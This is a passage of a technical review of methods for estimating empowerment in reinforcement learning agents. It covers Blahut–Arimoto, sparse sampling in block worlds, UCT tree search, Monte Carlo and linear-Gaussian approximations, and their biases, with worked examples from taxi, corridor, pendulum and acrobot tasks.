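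The bounds also assume that the outcome probabilities are correct. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the algorithm to text games using frequencies from sampled trajectories, and stops when the information changes by less than a millionth of a bit. This tolerance does not account for sampling error. Suppose two actions each lead to a fair coin toss, so neither influences the result. If we try each action once, the outcomes differ half the time, and the algorithm then correctly computes a capacity of 1 bit for the sampled table. The plug-in estimate therefore averages half a bit, although the true empowerment is zero. Running the algorithm for more iterations would not reduce this error, but collecting more samples would.

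### Fatal and redundant actions

One can also score states without the search, using the mutual information when the agent chooses actions uniformly at random. Jung and colleagues compare this score with capacity in a world with three states and two actions, where the agent can't leave state 3. They express both scores as an effective number of choices, the exponential of the information in nats.

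| Steps | State 1, uniform | State 1, capacity | State 2, uniform | State 2, capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.17 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 2 |

State 3 scores 1 throughout, which means the agent has no choice there. In state 2, the agent always has two distinguishable options, and the capacity score correctly reflects this at every horizon. The uniform score falls towards 1 because a growing share of the sequences ends in state 3. To within rounding, the figures for state 2 are what we would get if exactly one of the $2^n$ sequences avoided the dead end. At ten steps, the uniform score would then be 1.01, so state 2 would look almost as bad as state 3.

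In this world the distortion would not change a greedy agent's preferences, since both scores rank the three states in the same order at every horizon. But it could in a slightly larger world. Suppose we add a safe room where the agent's last action sets a switch as intended nine times out of ten. Both scores give the room 1.44 effective choices at every horizon. An agent that uses capacity as its score prefers state 2 to the room at every horizon, whereas one that uses uniform probing prefers state 2 at horizons of up to three steps and the room at longer ones.

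Uniform probing treats the agent as if it might blunder at any moment. An agent that uses it will tend to avoid ledges, narrow bridges and delicate balancing positions, even when it could easily act well there. Such an agent may appear prudent, but the prudence comes from skipping the maximisation and is not part of empowerment. (A designer might still want it in a robot with unreliable controls, although it would then be better to put the unreliability into the outcome table.)

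Redundant actions cause a similar problem even when no action is dangerous. In the 100-action example, removing 98 of the 99 equivalent actions would raise the uniform score from 0.056 to 0.693 nats, although the agent could still reach the same two states. Scores under uniform probing thus depend on how the designer divides behaviour into actions, whereas capacity doesn't change if the designer adds a duplicate action.

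### The taxi and its passenger

In the taxi world of Jung and colleagues, a taxi moves on a five-by-five grid with four marked locations. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to another. The taxi has six actions, four for moving and two for picking up and dropping off the passenger, which work only in the right place. These actions give 216 three-step sequences for each of the world's 500 states.

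Three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. It was generally high near the centre and low in the corners, but it rose at the passenger's location while the passenger was waiting, and at the destination once the passenger was aboard. The rise extended two steps away. The taxi must visit both places to do its job, although the program was given no information about that job.

However, the destination has an advantage that has little to do with passengers, because a successful delivery resets the world. The taxi jumps to the centre and a new passenger appears. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this jump makes the rise in empowerment at the destination larger. We can see how much larger by counting outcomes in a simplified version without noise or inner walls, where empowerment is the logarithm of the count. For the case without a reset, we assume that the passenger gets out.

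| Position of the taxi | Outcomes after three steps | Empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Corner with nothing to do | 10 | 2.30 |
| Corner where a passenger waits | 16 | 2.77 |
| Destination corner, passenger aboard, no reset | 16 | 2.77 |
| Destination corner, passenger aboard, reset | 23 | 3.14 |
| Centre | 21 | 3.04 |

Being able to deliver a passenger adds 0.47 nats at the destination, and the reset's jump to the centre adds another 0.36. More than half of the rise would therefore remain without the reset, but the destination would no longer score higher than the centre. In this simplified world it would also not be a local peak, because the cells beside the corner would have 16 outcomes too, and the count would increase from there towards the centre.

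A high score at the destination also doesn't imply that a greedy taxi would deliver the passenger. Jung and colleagues expected an agent that follows rising empowerment to find the important states quickly, but they showed only the map for this world. In the simplified count, a taxi at the destination with a passenger aboard has 23 possible outcomes. Delivering the passenger would take it to the centre, which has 21, so it would wait at the destination forever with the passenger in the car. It also wouldn't pick the passenger up in the first place, because the corner has 16 outcomes before the pick-up and 10 afterwards. The estimator is exact, so the failure comes from combining this objective with a greedy policy.

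### The cost of listing every sequence

Blahut–Arimoto needs a table with a row of outcome probabilities for every action sequence. With three actions, there are 243 five-step sequences and 59,049 ten-step ones. If the agent can sense 1,000 different states, the ten-step table has 59 million entries, and the program needs a separate table for each state it scores.

The number of rounds is much less of a problem. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) reports that the classical bound on the rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of sequences, so it only doubles when the horizon doubles. It also proves that the algorithm reaches a rough approximation exponentially fast. Faster convergence does little to extend the horizon, because even a single round must go through the whole table.

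Work on communication channels shows roughly how far brute force can go. For a channel that randomly deletes bits from a message, earlier researchers had run Blahut–Arimoto on messages of 17 bits and then 28. Pinto and Ribeiro used graphics processors to reach 31 bits, though only for outputs of up to 18 bits. A 31-bit message has about 2.1 billion possible values, as many as the action sequences of an agent that has two actions and looks 31 steps ahead. That many sequences would cover 19 steps with three actions, or 7 steps with the 17 actions of Crafter. The deletion channel's structure also let Pinto and Ribeiro compute the probabilities from stored tables for messages half as long. This shortcut isn't available in an arbitrary world, and an agent needs a new calculation for each state it might enter.

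Jung and colleagues limited action sequences to three steps for a pendulum and a bicycle and five for an acrobot, a simulated gymnast on a bar. Their version for continuous states, which replaces the sum over outcomes with random samples, compares every sequence with every other, so the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With three actions, going from five steps to ten would multiply it by 59,049.

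To look further ahead, they held each imagined action constant for several simulation steps. In the acrobot, holding each of five actions for four steps covers 20 simulation steps with 243 action sequences instead of 3.5 billion. The result is a lower bound on the empowerment of an agent that can change its action at every step. The bound is likely to be loosest where rapid corrections matter, because the imagined agent can't make them.

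A short horizon rules out some behaviour entirely. Jung and colleagues call places that give access to otherwise unreachable parts of the world "gateways", and note that empowerment typically detects them only within the action horizon. A taxi at the centre needs four moves to reach a corner and a fifth action to pick up a passenger there. With a three-step horizon, its empowerment is the same whichever corner the passenger is in. A five-step horizon would register the pick-up, but it involves 7,776 action sequences instead of 216.

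Preparation is difficult for the same reason. If an agent senses whether it is holding a key, a nearby key will attract it as a passenger attracts the taxi. But the room that the key unlocks adds nothing to the score until the agent can fetch the key, reach the door and go through it within the horizon. An agent with a five-step horizon that starves after 100 steps without food can't detect the danger until its last five steps, which is too late if the food is eight steps away. In Crafter, a seven-step horizon is hardly long enough to include gathering material, building a shelter and benefiting from it when enemies arrive. An agent that builds shelters because of empowerment therefore needs an estimator with a longer horizon than exhaustive listing allows.

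Many control problems don't require such foresight. Jung and colleagues argue that in smooth physical systems, an agent can often tell from nearby states which direction leads to high empowerment, so a short horizon can guide it to distant states. None of their three mechanical systems contains a gateway, so success on a pendulum gives little reason to expect that the same short-horizon agent would fetch a key.

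## Sampling and tree search when action sequences are too many to list

There are soon too many action sequences to run them all, but many are redundant. In the corridor, for example, 81 four-step sequences lead to only five cells. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate empowerment from a small fraction of the sequences.

### Counting end states from random sequences

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used the simplest method, which they call sparse sampling. The program simulates $m$ random action sequences and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a deterministic world, one visit to a state proves that the agent can reach it. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true empowerment, and it is too low only when the samples miss reachable states.

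If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, all $m$ sequences miss that state with probability $(1-p(s))^m$. The average number of states found is then

$$|S|-\sum_{s}(1-p(s))^m$$

where $|S|$ is the number of reachable states. Salge and colleagues call this formula approximate because one sample can't discover two states. In fact the average is exact, and the approximation enters only when they take its logarithm to predict the average estimate.

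Tests of the method used made-up worlds with ten reachable states. Well under 50 samples gave a good estimate when all ten were equally likely, but uneven distributions needed more. If one state has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the formula gives an average of 6.7 distinct states found after 100 samples.

The corridor has the same problem at four steps, where the true empowerment is 2.32 bits in every cell:

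| Starting cell | Sequences ending in cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average cells found by 20 random sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end) | 35, 26, 14, 5, 1 | 3.9 |
| 3 (centre) | 14, 17, 19, 17, 14 | 4.9 |

From the end, only one sequence in 81 reaches the far cell, so 20 random sequences find it 22% of the time. From the centre, 20 random sequences find all five cells 93% of the time. A greedy agent that uses these estimates will prefer the centre, although exact empowerment is no higher there.

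Finding the far cell with 95% probability would take 241 random sequences, about three times as many as the complete list. With eight steps instead of four, 20 sequences would find it 81% of the time, because a sequence can waste a few moves and still reach the cell. Sampling is most likely to miss states that take every available step to reach.

### Agents that rebuild a block world

Salge and colleagues used sparse sampling to control an agent in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, take or place a block in any of the six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry one block and climb one block at a time. Only its final position counts as an outcome.

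Before each move, the program scored the state that each action would lead to, using 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps per state. This required about 180,000 simulated steps per decision. An exhaustive list would contain about 15 million billion sequences for each state.

In a small world half filled with earth, the agent usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. An agent that couldn't climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. A flying agent cleared a shaft down the middle and destroyed the blocks. All three had the same objective and estimator, so these differences came only from how they could move.

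In a second world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Touching the lava would kill it, and a dead agent stays in one position. The agent typically took a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed. The program chose only the next action, so each step towards building the bridge had to raise the estimate by itself.

The third world had lava spreading from one corner. Most agents put down a block and stood on it as an island. Some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

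Every trial began from the same state, so the differences between trials came from the random sampling. Early on, the estimates for all the actions were between about 55 and 65 reachable positions, close enough for sampling error to change their ranking. Once the lava was close, a fatal action scored so far below the others that sampling error no longer mattered. The agent therefore survived because of the objective, but whether it ended up on an island or in a cave depended largely on sampling error.

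Salge and colleagues consider the errors useful. Random variation can move an agent away from a local peak, where an exact greedy agent would stay. Undercounting also makes the agent prefer places it can reach in many ways, so it doesn't depend on a single route that something might block. But a bottleneck that leads to a large new area is often a single route too, so the agent may undervalue that area.

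### Tree search with the UCT rule

Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) tested such a bottleneck in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*. An agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. To cross, it had to begin with four specific moves in order. A random sequence had a 1 in 20,736 chance of starting with those moves, and the budget of 10,000 simulated steps allowed only about 900 sequences. With random sampling, the agent started towards the bridge in 2% of trials.

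Tree search is meant to concentrate sampling on more promising action sequences. UCT (upper confidence bound applied to trees) is a rule for choosing which branch to explore next. Game-playing programs use it to find moves that win often, but here it is used to find moves that lead to many different end states.

1. Start a tree at the agent's present state, with one branch for each action.
2. Follow the tree downwards. Wherever some actions are still untried, pick one of them at random.
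3. At the horizon, record the agent's sensed state and add it to a set kept at every node on the path back to the root.
4. Where every action has been tried, follow the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{r_c}{v_c}+0.01\sqrt{\frac{\ln v_{\text{root}}}{v_c}}$$

5. When the budget runs out, take the first action whose set is largest.

Here $r_c$ is the number of different end states found through branch $c$, $v_c$ is the number of visits to that branch, and $v_{\text{root}}$ is the number of visits to the root. The ratio $r_c/v_c$ starts at 1 for every branch, because the first visit always finds a new state. It falls when further visits end in states already found. If an action is fatal, every visit to its branch ends in the same position, so the ratio drops to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the search moves to other branches. The second term sends the search back to branches it has visited less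 often. Salge and colleagues chose its weight of 0.01 by experiment.

They also tried three modifications:

- Novelty bias gives extra credit to a branch for finding states that its sister branches haven't found.
- Full branching tries every possible last action instead of one.
- Aggregated empowerment counts the states that the agent passes through as well as those where it ends.

The methods were compared with an exact answer in 1,000 random worlds, looking only four actions ahead. An exhaustive search to that depth took 22,621 simulated steps per world. With the fewest steps, all the methods chose the best action about a quarter of the time, roughly as often as a random choice would. With more steps, but still far fewer than the exhaustive search, the modified tree searches did better than random sampling. Random sampling caught up somewhat as the number of steps approached that of the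 exhaustive search.

Plain UCT hardly helped at the bridge, where it chose the right first move in less than 5% of trials. UCT can favour a branch only after some sequence has found new states there, and almost no sequence crossed the bridge. With all three modifications, the agent chose correctly in 52% of trials. Most of the improvement came from full branching and aggregated empowerment. Aggregating empowerment changes the quantity being measured, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, so the 52% doesn't show how well tree search estimates ordinary empowerment.

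Tree search can also introduce bias. The final choice depends on how many states are in each action's set, and a branch that gets more visits has more chances to add to its set. If two actions lead to equally empowered states, the one whose early sequences happened to find more states will get more visits and may end up with a higher count. As in sparse sampling, the count can't exceed the true number of reachable states, but how far it falls short now depends on how often the search visited each branch.

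### Keeping only the most useful sequences

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv extended the horizon in *Impoverished Empowerment* by building long sequences out of short ones. Their program first lists every short sequence and computes the capacity exactly. It then uses the information bottleneck to group sequences with similar outcomes, and keeps one sequence from each group. From the end of each kept sequence, the program tries every continuation of the same length and selects again.

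An agent with four actions has about 1.07 billion possible 15-step sequences. Anthony and colleagues built 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, keeping 16 sequences after each round. This requires examining $4^5=1{,}024$ sequences in the first round and $16\times1{,}024$ in each later round, for a total of 33,792, or about 1/32,000 of the full list.

In a grid with walls, the surviving 15-step sequences reached far out in the four compass directions and to more than half of the eight further corner points, all well beyond the horizon of a single five-step calculation. The method can still discard the start of a valuable long sequence if that start doesn't look useful after five steps.

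The selection has the opposite bias to random sampling, because it favours end states that are hard to reach. In one three-step example, 64 sequences led to 16 end states. When the program could keep 16 sequences, it kept one for each state. With a limit of 12, it dropped the four states with the most sequences leading to them. When it kept only four of 4,096 six-step sequences, each was typically the only route to its end state.

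Empowerment itself doesn't explain this preference. In a deterministic world, any 12 different end states carry $\log_2 12=3.58$ bits, whichever 12 they are. A measure from a later paper, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, shows how the preference can arise. It defines the contribution of one sequence to the total information as

$$I(a;S)=p(a)\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

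A sequence's contribution is its divergence in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm multiplied by its probability. Sequences that lead to the same end state share that state's probability, so a sequence contributes most when no other sequence reaches its end state. From an end of the corridor, the only four-step sequence that reaches the far cell contributes 0.46 bits, while the 35 sequences that finish in the starting cell contribute 0.013 bits each. A program that ranks sequences by contribution will therefore give the top rank to the sequence that random sampling is most likely to miss.

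Adding a little noise makes the selected sequences more varied. Without noise, two neighbouring end cells are as useful as two in different rooms, and a selection of four sequences didn't always cover all four rooms of a test grid. When Anthony and colleagues gave each action a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, neighbouring outcomes overlapped, so the selection favoured ends that were farther apart. Some of the selected sequences included a push against a wall on the way through a doorway.

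This method produces a repertoire of behaviour rather than a score for each state. If every state can supply 16 distinguishable sequences, every state has a limited empowerment of 4 bits, and a greedy agent cannot use that value to choose between them. Anthony and colleagues write that they gave up ranking states by empowerment so that they could pick out desirable patterns of action. The abstract of *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* describes a later extension that groups sequences by how much their possible futures overlap, with tests on a game like Pac-Man, a gambling problem and a box-pushing puzzle.

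### Noise that looks like control

Counting end states doesn't work in a noisy world. Suppose the agent's controls are disconnected and chance puts it in any of the five corridor cells with equal probability. The samples would soon include all five cells, so the count would give 2.32 bits, although the true empowerment is zero. The estimator has to measure how much the outcome depends on the agent's choice.

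The plug-in estimate uses the outcome frequencies observed when each action sequence is run several times. With $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ samples, a plug-in entropy estimate is too low by about $(k-1)/(2n)$ nats on average.

This affects both entropies in the mutual information. The overall entropy of the outcome uses all $N$ samples, so it is too low by $(k-1)/2N$. The entropy given the sequence uses only $N/m$ samples for each of the $m$ sequences, so it is too low by $m(k-1)/2N$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves an estimate that is too high by about

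$$\frac{(m-1)(k-1)}{2N}$$

With 81 sequences, 5 outcomes and 810 samples, this is 0.20 nats, or 0.28 bits. The formula is accurate only when each sequence has many samples. With exactly ten samples per sequence and five equally likely outcomes, the plug-in estimate averages 0.33 bits.

A cell where every sequence always leads to the same outcome also has zero empowerment, but there the estimate is exactly zero because the frequencies have no sampling error. A greedy agent will therefore prefer a cell where outcomes are pure chance, although it has no control in either cell. Noise that reduces the agent's control would make a place less attractive under exact empowerment, but sampling can reverse that preference if the bias is larger than the loss of control.

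More samples reduce the bias, but lowering it to 0.01 bits in this example would take about 23,000 samples per cell. Each further step triples the number of sequences, and so triples the number of samples needed to keep the bias the same.

### How maximisation enlarges the error

So far the estimate has given every sequence the same weight. Empowerment requires the weights that maximise mutual information, and finding them from a sampled table increases the error. For example, suppose a lamp comes on half the time whatever the agent does, and the agent tries each of its 81 sequences four times. With equal weights, the plug-in estimate averages 0.22 bits, although the true value is zero.

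The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would usually return a full bit from the same data, which would mean perfect control over the lamp, even though the agent can't influence it. For any given sequence, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the lamp is on after all four trials, and the same chance that it is off after all four. With 81 sequences, there is a 99% chance that at least one is always followed by the lamp being on and at least one other by it being off. The algorithm then gives half the weight to the sequences that were always followed by "on" and half to those always followed by "off".

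The greedy behaviour policy maximises again when it picks the next state with the highest score. Suppose the agent compares 12 states with the same true empowerment, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The highest of the 12 estimates will be about 0.16 bits too high on average, even if no single estimate is biased. If some states have noisier estimates than others, the agent will pick those states more often than their true empowerment justifies.

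These two maximisations harm sparse sampling less in a deterministic world. The agent may still choose the wrong state, but the count for that state can't exceed the true count.

### Varying only the first action

One way to avoid listing every action sequence is to vary a single action. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grid worlds where an AI assistant helps one person, the user, while a bystander pursues a separate goal in the same space. They asked whether an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment would reduce the bystander's.

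Their formula for empowerment is the mutual information between a person's whole action sequence and the final state, without a search for the best probing distribution. The printed algorithm estimates something narrower:

1. Choose a first action for the person, while everyone else acts at random.
2. Let everyone, including that person, act at random for the remaining steps, and record the person's final position.
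3. Repeat this $N$ times for each first action.
4. Compute the plug-in mutual information between the first action and the final position, with equal weights on the actions.

The cost of this procedure grows only in proportion to the horizon, instead of exponentially. But the random steps gradually erase the effect of the first action. The exact values for the corridor, without any sampling error, are:

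| Steps | First action only, centre | First action only, end | Empowerment, centre | Empowerment, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Empowerment rises with the horizon because a longer plan can reach more cells. The first-action score falls because it measures the effect of one choice, which later random behaviour weakens. As the score falls, the plug-in bias becomes larger relative to it. With ten simulated futures per action, the bias at four steps would be about 0.19 bits, as large as the true score at the centre.

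At long horizons, only choices with lasting effects keep a high score. Suppose a large hall has a cupboard that locks permanently when the agent steps inside. In the middle of the hall, the effect of any one step soon disappears. At the cupboard door, if one of three actions leads inside, the score stays near 0.92 bits for as long as agents that stay in the hall rarely enter the cupboard later. An agent guided by this score would go to the door and stay there, even though being there adds hardly any empowerment.

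Yang and colleagues used a horizon of three steps in all their experiments, so some of the effect of the first action should remain. They reported that the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how they trained it. The choice of estimator probably doesn't matter in the most direct cases, such as when a box traps the bystander in a corner, because the bystander then has little influence over its own position by either measure. Estimating over whole action sequences could still change the percentages, because a barrier two steps away may cut off many cells while barely changing the effect of the first step.

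The simulated futures also omit the assistant's learned policy. The assistant acts at random in them, so its policy affects the scores only through the states it brings about. If an assistant reliably undid whatever the bystander did next, the bystander's loss of control would be reflected in the formula's value but not in the algorithm's estimate.

The random futures may also have changed what the assistants learned. When Yang and colleagues gave the assistant the power to freeze the bystander, an assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for one that maximised the user's estimated empowerment. They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that the bystander moves randomly, which leaves the assistant little reason to freeze it. If they are right, the gap might disappear with a simulated bystander that headed for its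 goal, as the real one did during training.

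## Estimating empowerment in continuous systems

A pendulum's angle and velocity can take infinitely many values, so a program can't count end states or fill in a table of outcome probabilities. Sorting the values into bins creates artefacts at the bin edges. According to Salge and colleagues, a standard nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information doesn't help either, because it needs the joint distribution of actions and outcomes in advance, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm changes that distribution in every round.

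The methods that work assume a shape for the outcome distribution, usually a Gaussian. Monte Carlo integration uses a list of action sequences and samples their outcomes. Linear-Gaussian methods treat the effect of the actions as linear and don't need a list.

### Monte Carlo integration

Jung and colleagues kept the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm but replaced its sum over outcomes with an average over random samples. Their transition model gives every action sequence $a$ a Gaussian distribution over outcomes, $p(s\mid a)$, with a known mean and variance.

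1. Draw $M$ outcomes from the Gaussian of each sequence.
2. Compute the density of every outcome under every sequence's Gaussian.
3. Estimate how far each sequence's outcomes diverge from the average:

$$d(a)\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p(s_{a,j}\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s_{a,j}\mid b)}$$

4. Reweight the sequences and return to step 3 with the same samples.

Step 2 takes the most computation and memory. With $m$ sequences and $M$ samples per sequence, it produces $m^2M$ densities, which the program has to store and go through again in every round. An agent with three actions has 243 five-step sequences, so 100 samples per sequence produce 5.9 million densities, or about 47 megabytes at eight bytes per number. Ten-step sequences would require 349 billion densities and 2.8 terabytes.

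Noise doesn't inflate this estimate the way it inflates the plug-in estimate. If every sequence has the same outcome distribution, the ratio in step 3 is 1 for every sample, so the score is exactly zero. For a fixed probing distribution, the sampling errors also average out, because the program uses the model's densities instead of observed frequencies. Searching for the best weights still adds some upward bias, as it does with the plug-in estimate.

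### The pendulum, the bicycle and the acrobot

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three simulated machines. In the first set of experiments, they gave the program the equations of motion. The agent acted greedily, and the estimator used 200 samples per sequence.

| Task | Imagined actions | Sequences | Noise variance | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 actions of 0.2 seconds, 5 torques | 125 | 0.01 | Swings up and stays upright |
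| Bicycle | 3 actions, each held for 4 steps, 5 controls | 125 | 0.001 | Stays up from a wide range of starts |
| Acrobot | 5 actions, each held for 4 steps, 3 controls | 243 | 0.01 | Swings up into a handstand and stays there |

The pendulum's motor could produce at most 5 newton-metres, about half of what it would need to hold the pole horizontal, so it had to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy. The agent looked only 0.6 seconds ahead, yet its swing-up was close to the fastest possible, which Jung and colleagues computed separately using an explicit penalty for being away from the top.

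The bicycle moved at 10 kilometres per hour and counted as fallen, with zero empowerment, once it leaned more than 12 degrees. Jung and colleagues started it at various leans and roll rates and checked whether it stayed up for 20 seconds. Many failures began in positions from which no rider could recover, but an estimation error caused one. Starting upright, the agent recovered from a roll of 20 degrees per second in one direction but fell when it rolled at the same rate in the other. With more samples, it recovered from both.

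A small estimation error can matter because the candidate states have similar empowerment. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of about 1 nat, an average over 25,000 samples is off by about 0.006 nats. Near the point of no return, neighbouring states may differ by less than that.

The acrobot is a two-link robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and can apply force only at the hips. Two of its controls applied full torque, one in each direction. These can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third control, a balancing controller they had designed for that position. That controller can't swing the acrobot up by itself, so the swing-up came from the empowerment score, but the balancing came partly from the designers.

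The third control, the balancing controller, may also have made the handstand more attractive. Away from the handstand it saturates at full torque in one direction or the other, which duplicates an existing control. Five choices between two distinct torques give at most 32 outcomes, or 3.47 nats. Near the handstand it produces intermediate torques, which raises the limit to 243 outcomes, or 5.49 nats. A map computed without the balancing controller would show how much of the peak remains.

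In all three tasks, the designers adjusted the estimator's settings to get the behaviour they wanted. Jung and colleagues report that they chose the shortest horizon that achieved "the desired effect", and that they knew no better way to set the horizon, time step and noise together than trial and error. Too little noise gives all states similar scores, and too much makes the outcomes hard to distinguish. The experiments show that one rule can produce three kinds of balancing with suitable settings, but an agent with no designer to check the result would have no reason to pick those settings.

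### Learning the transition model

In a further experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves. Jung and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. The model predicted one step at a time, so to predict three steps ahead, the program fed the mean of each prediction into the next one and dropped the variance. The final variance therefore reflected only the last step.

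Jung and colleagues note that this understates the variance, and they considered the error negligible over such short horizons. Understated variance makes outcomes look easier to tell apart, so it pushes empowerment up. The push isn't equal everywhere. Suppose a single variable follows

$$s_{t+1}=\lambda s_t+a_t+z_t$$

where $z_t$ is fresh noise of variance $\nu$ and the squared actions may add up to $P$ on average. Over three steps the motion amplifies actions and noise by the same factors. Their ratio stays at $P/\nu$, and the exact capacity is $\tfrac12\ln(1+P/\nu)$ for any $\lambda$. The shortcut amplifies the actions but leaves out the amplified noise. With $P/\nu=10$, the scores in nats are:

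| | Exact | Mean carried forward only |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations grow, $\lambda=1.2$ | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| Deviations shrink, $\lambda=0.8$ | 1.20 | 1.53 |

A greedy agent that uses the shortcut would seek out the unstable state, although both states have equal empowerment. If the only noise is in the final sensor reading, the unstable state does have higher empowerment and the shortcut does no harm. So the error matters most for a machine whose motors or surroundings add noise at every step.

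The learning agent also received a bonus for uncertainty. The less certain the model was about a next state, the closer the program moved that state's score to its maximum of $\ln125=4.83$ nats. The agent's early exploration therefore came more from this bonus than from empowerment. The agent reached the upright region after about 250 steps and settled into its final behaviour within three episodes of 500 steps.

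Jung and colleagues compared empowerment with RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that treats unvisited states as highly rewarding. RMAX was slower, needing between 23 and 165 episodes depending on how finely it divided the state space, but it then did somewhat better on the explicit cost function. Much of the difference in speed may come from the models. The empowerment agent's Gaussian process generalises from a few samples to nearby states, while RMAX had to visit almost every grid cell and also learn the cost.

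### Linear-Gaussian channels and water-filling

All of Jung and colleagues' applications had to run offline, according to Salge and colleagues. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, presented a much faster method, the quasi-linear Gaussian approximation, which also produced their pendulum maps. It assumes that, close to a given state, the outcome $S$ depends linearly on the actions:

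$$S=TA+Z$$

Here $A$ lists all the actions up to the horizon, $Z$ is Gaussian noise, and each entry of the matrix $T$ is the change in one sensed variable per unit of one action. The calculation has four steps.

1. Simulate the system up to the horizon with no actions.
2. Compute $T$ from the effect of small changes in each action.
3. Find the singular values of $T$. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the stretches.
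4. Treat each axis as a separate channel and divide the power budget $P$ between them.

If the noise has variance $N$ along every axis, the gain $g_i$ in the earlier pendulum formula is $\sigma_i^2/N$, and the capacity in nats is

$$C=\max_{\sum_i P_i\le P}\;\sum_i\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2P_i}{N}\right)$$

If the noise is correlated or unequal, one first rescales the sensed variables so that it becomes equal in all directions.

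The rule for dividing the power is called water-filling. Imagine a tank with an uneven floor, where the floor under channel $i$ has height $N/\sigma_i^2$. Pour in an amount $P$ of water, and the depth over each part of the floor is that channel's share:

$$P_i=\max\!\left(0,\;w-\frac{N}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $w$ is the water level. Take two channels with stretches of 3 and 1 and a noise variance of 1, so the floors are at 0.11 and 1. A power of 0.5 all goes to the first channel and gives $\tfrac12\ln 5.5=0.85$ nats. The second channel receives nothing until the power exceeds 0.89. With a power of 2, the level is 1.56, the shares are 1.44 and 0.56, and the capacity is 1.54 nats. An equal split would give 1.50.

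In the review by Salge and colleagues and at least one later paper, this formula appears with $\sigma_i$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$. A program that uses that version could rank states wrongly. With a power of 2.5 and unit noise, a state with stretches of 4 and 0.25 has an empowerment of 1.86 nats, and one with stretches of 2 and 2 has 1.79. Omitting the squares reverses the order, giving scores of 1.20 and 1.25.

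The main advantage of the linear method is that it can handle long horizons. A pendulum simulated in steps of 0.01 seconds takes 130 actions to cover 1.3 seconds. Even with only two torques to choose from, there are about $10^{39}$ possible action sequences, which is too many to enumerate, whereas the linear method needs one matrix with 130 columns.

### What small perturbations leave out

The matrix $T$ describes the effects of small actions around doing nothing. Suppose an agent's final position equals its action, except that a wall at distance $d$ stops it. For any positive $d$, a small enough action has its full effect. The linear score is therefore the same beside the wall as in the open, and a greedy agent has no reason to move away. True empowerment is lower beside the wall, because all pushes towards it longer than $d$ end in the same place.

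Contacts cause the opposite error. If a box stands a metre away, small actions never touch it, so its position adds nothing to $T$. The agent can still go and push the box, but the linear score counts that option only when the simulated trajectory already involves contact. Salge and colleagues make a milder point, that the method softens the sudden appearance of new options, which discrete empowerment picks out well. Those sudden changes include the gateways that a short horizon already tends to miss, and a longer horizon doesn't help here if getting through takes more than a small perturbation.

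The linear score can also be too high. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, the linear model predicts that a kick of 1 radian per second will shift the angle after 1.3 seconds by 9.4 radians if the pendulum starts upright, and by 0.26 radians if it starts at the bottom. The first shift is one and a half turns, but an angle reading repeats after one turn, so the linear score counts some outcomes as different that the sensor can't distinguish. The upright position may still deserve the higher score, but the linear method exaggerates the difference unless the imagined actions are very small.

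Another Gaussian approximation overestimates empowerment when the future splits into separate branches. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) allows actions to have nonlinear effects but summarises all the possible outcomes with a single Gaussian. Empowerment can then be calculated with a formula instead of samples, and the paper's empowerment map for a pendulum peaks at the upright position. Suppose an agent can make a ball on a ridge roll to −10 or +10, with a noise variance of 1. Two well-separated outcomes carry $\ln2=0.69$ nats. A single Gaussian that covers both has a variance of 101, which gives $\tfrac12\ln101=2.31$ nats, as if the agent could also stop the ball anywhere in between.

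### Learning the channel from samples

One can also fit the line to actions of realistic size. In the wall example, let the actions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the best-fitting line then equals the probability that an action doesn't reach the wall. With a noise variance of 0.01 the scores are:

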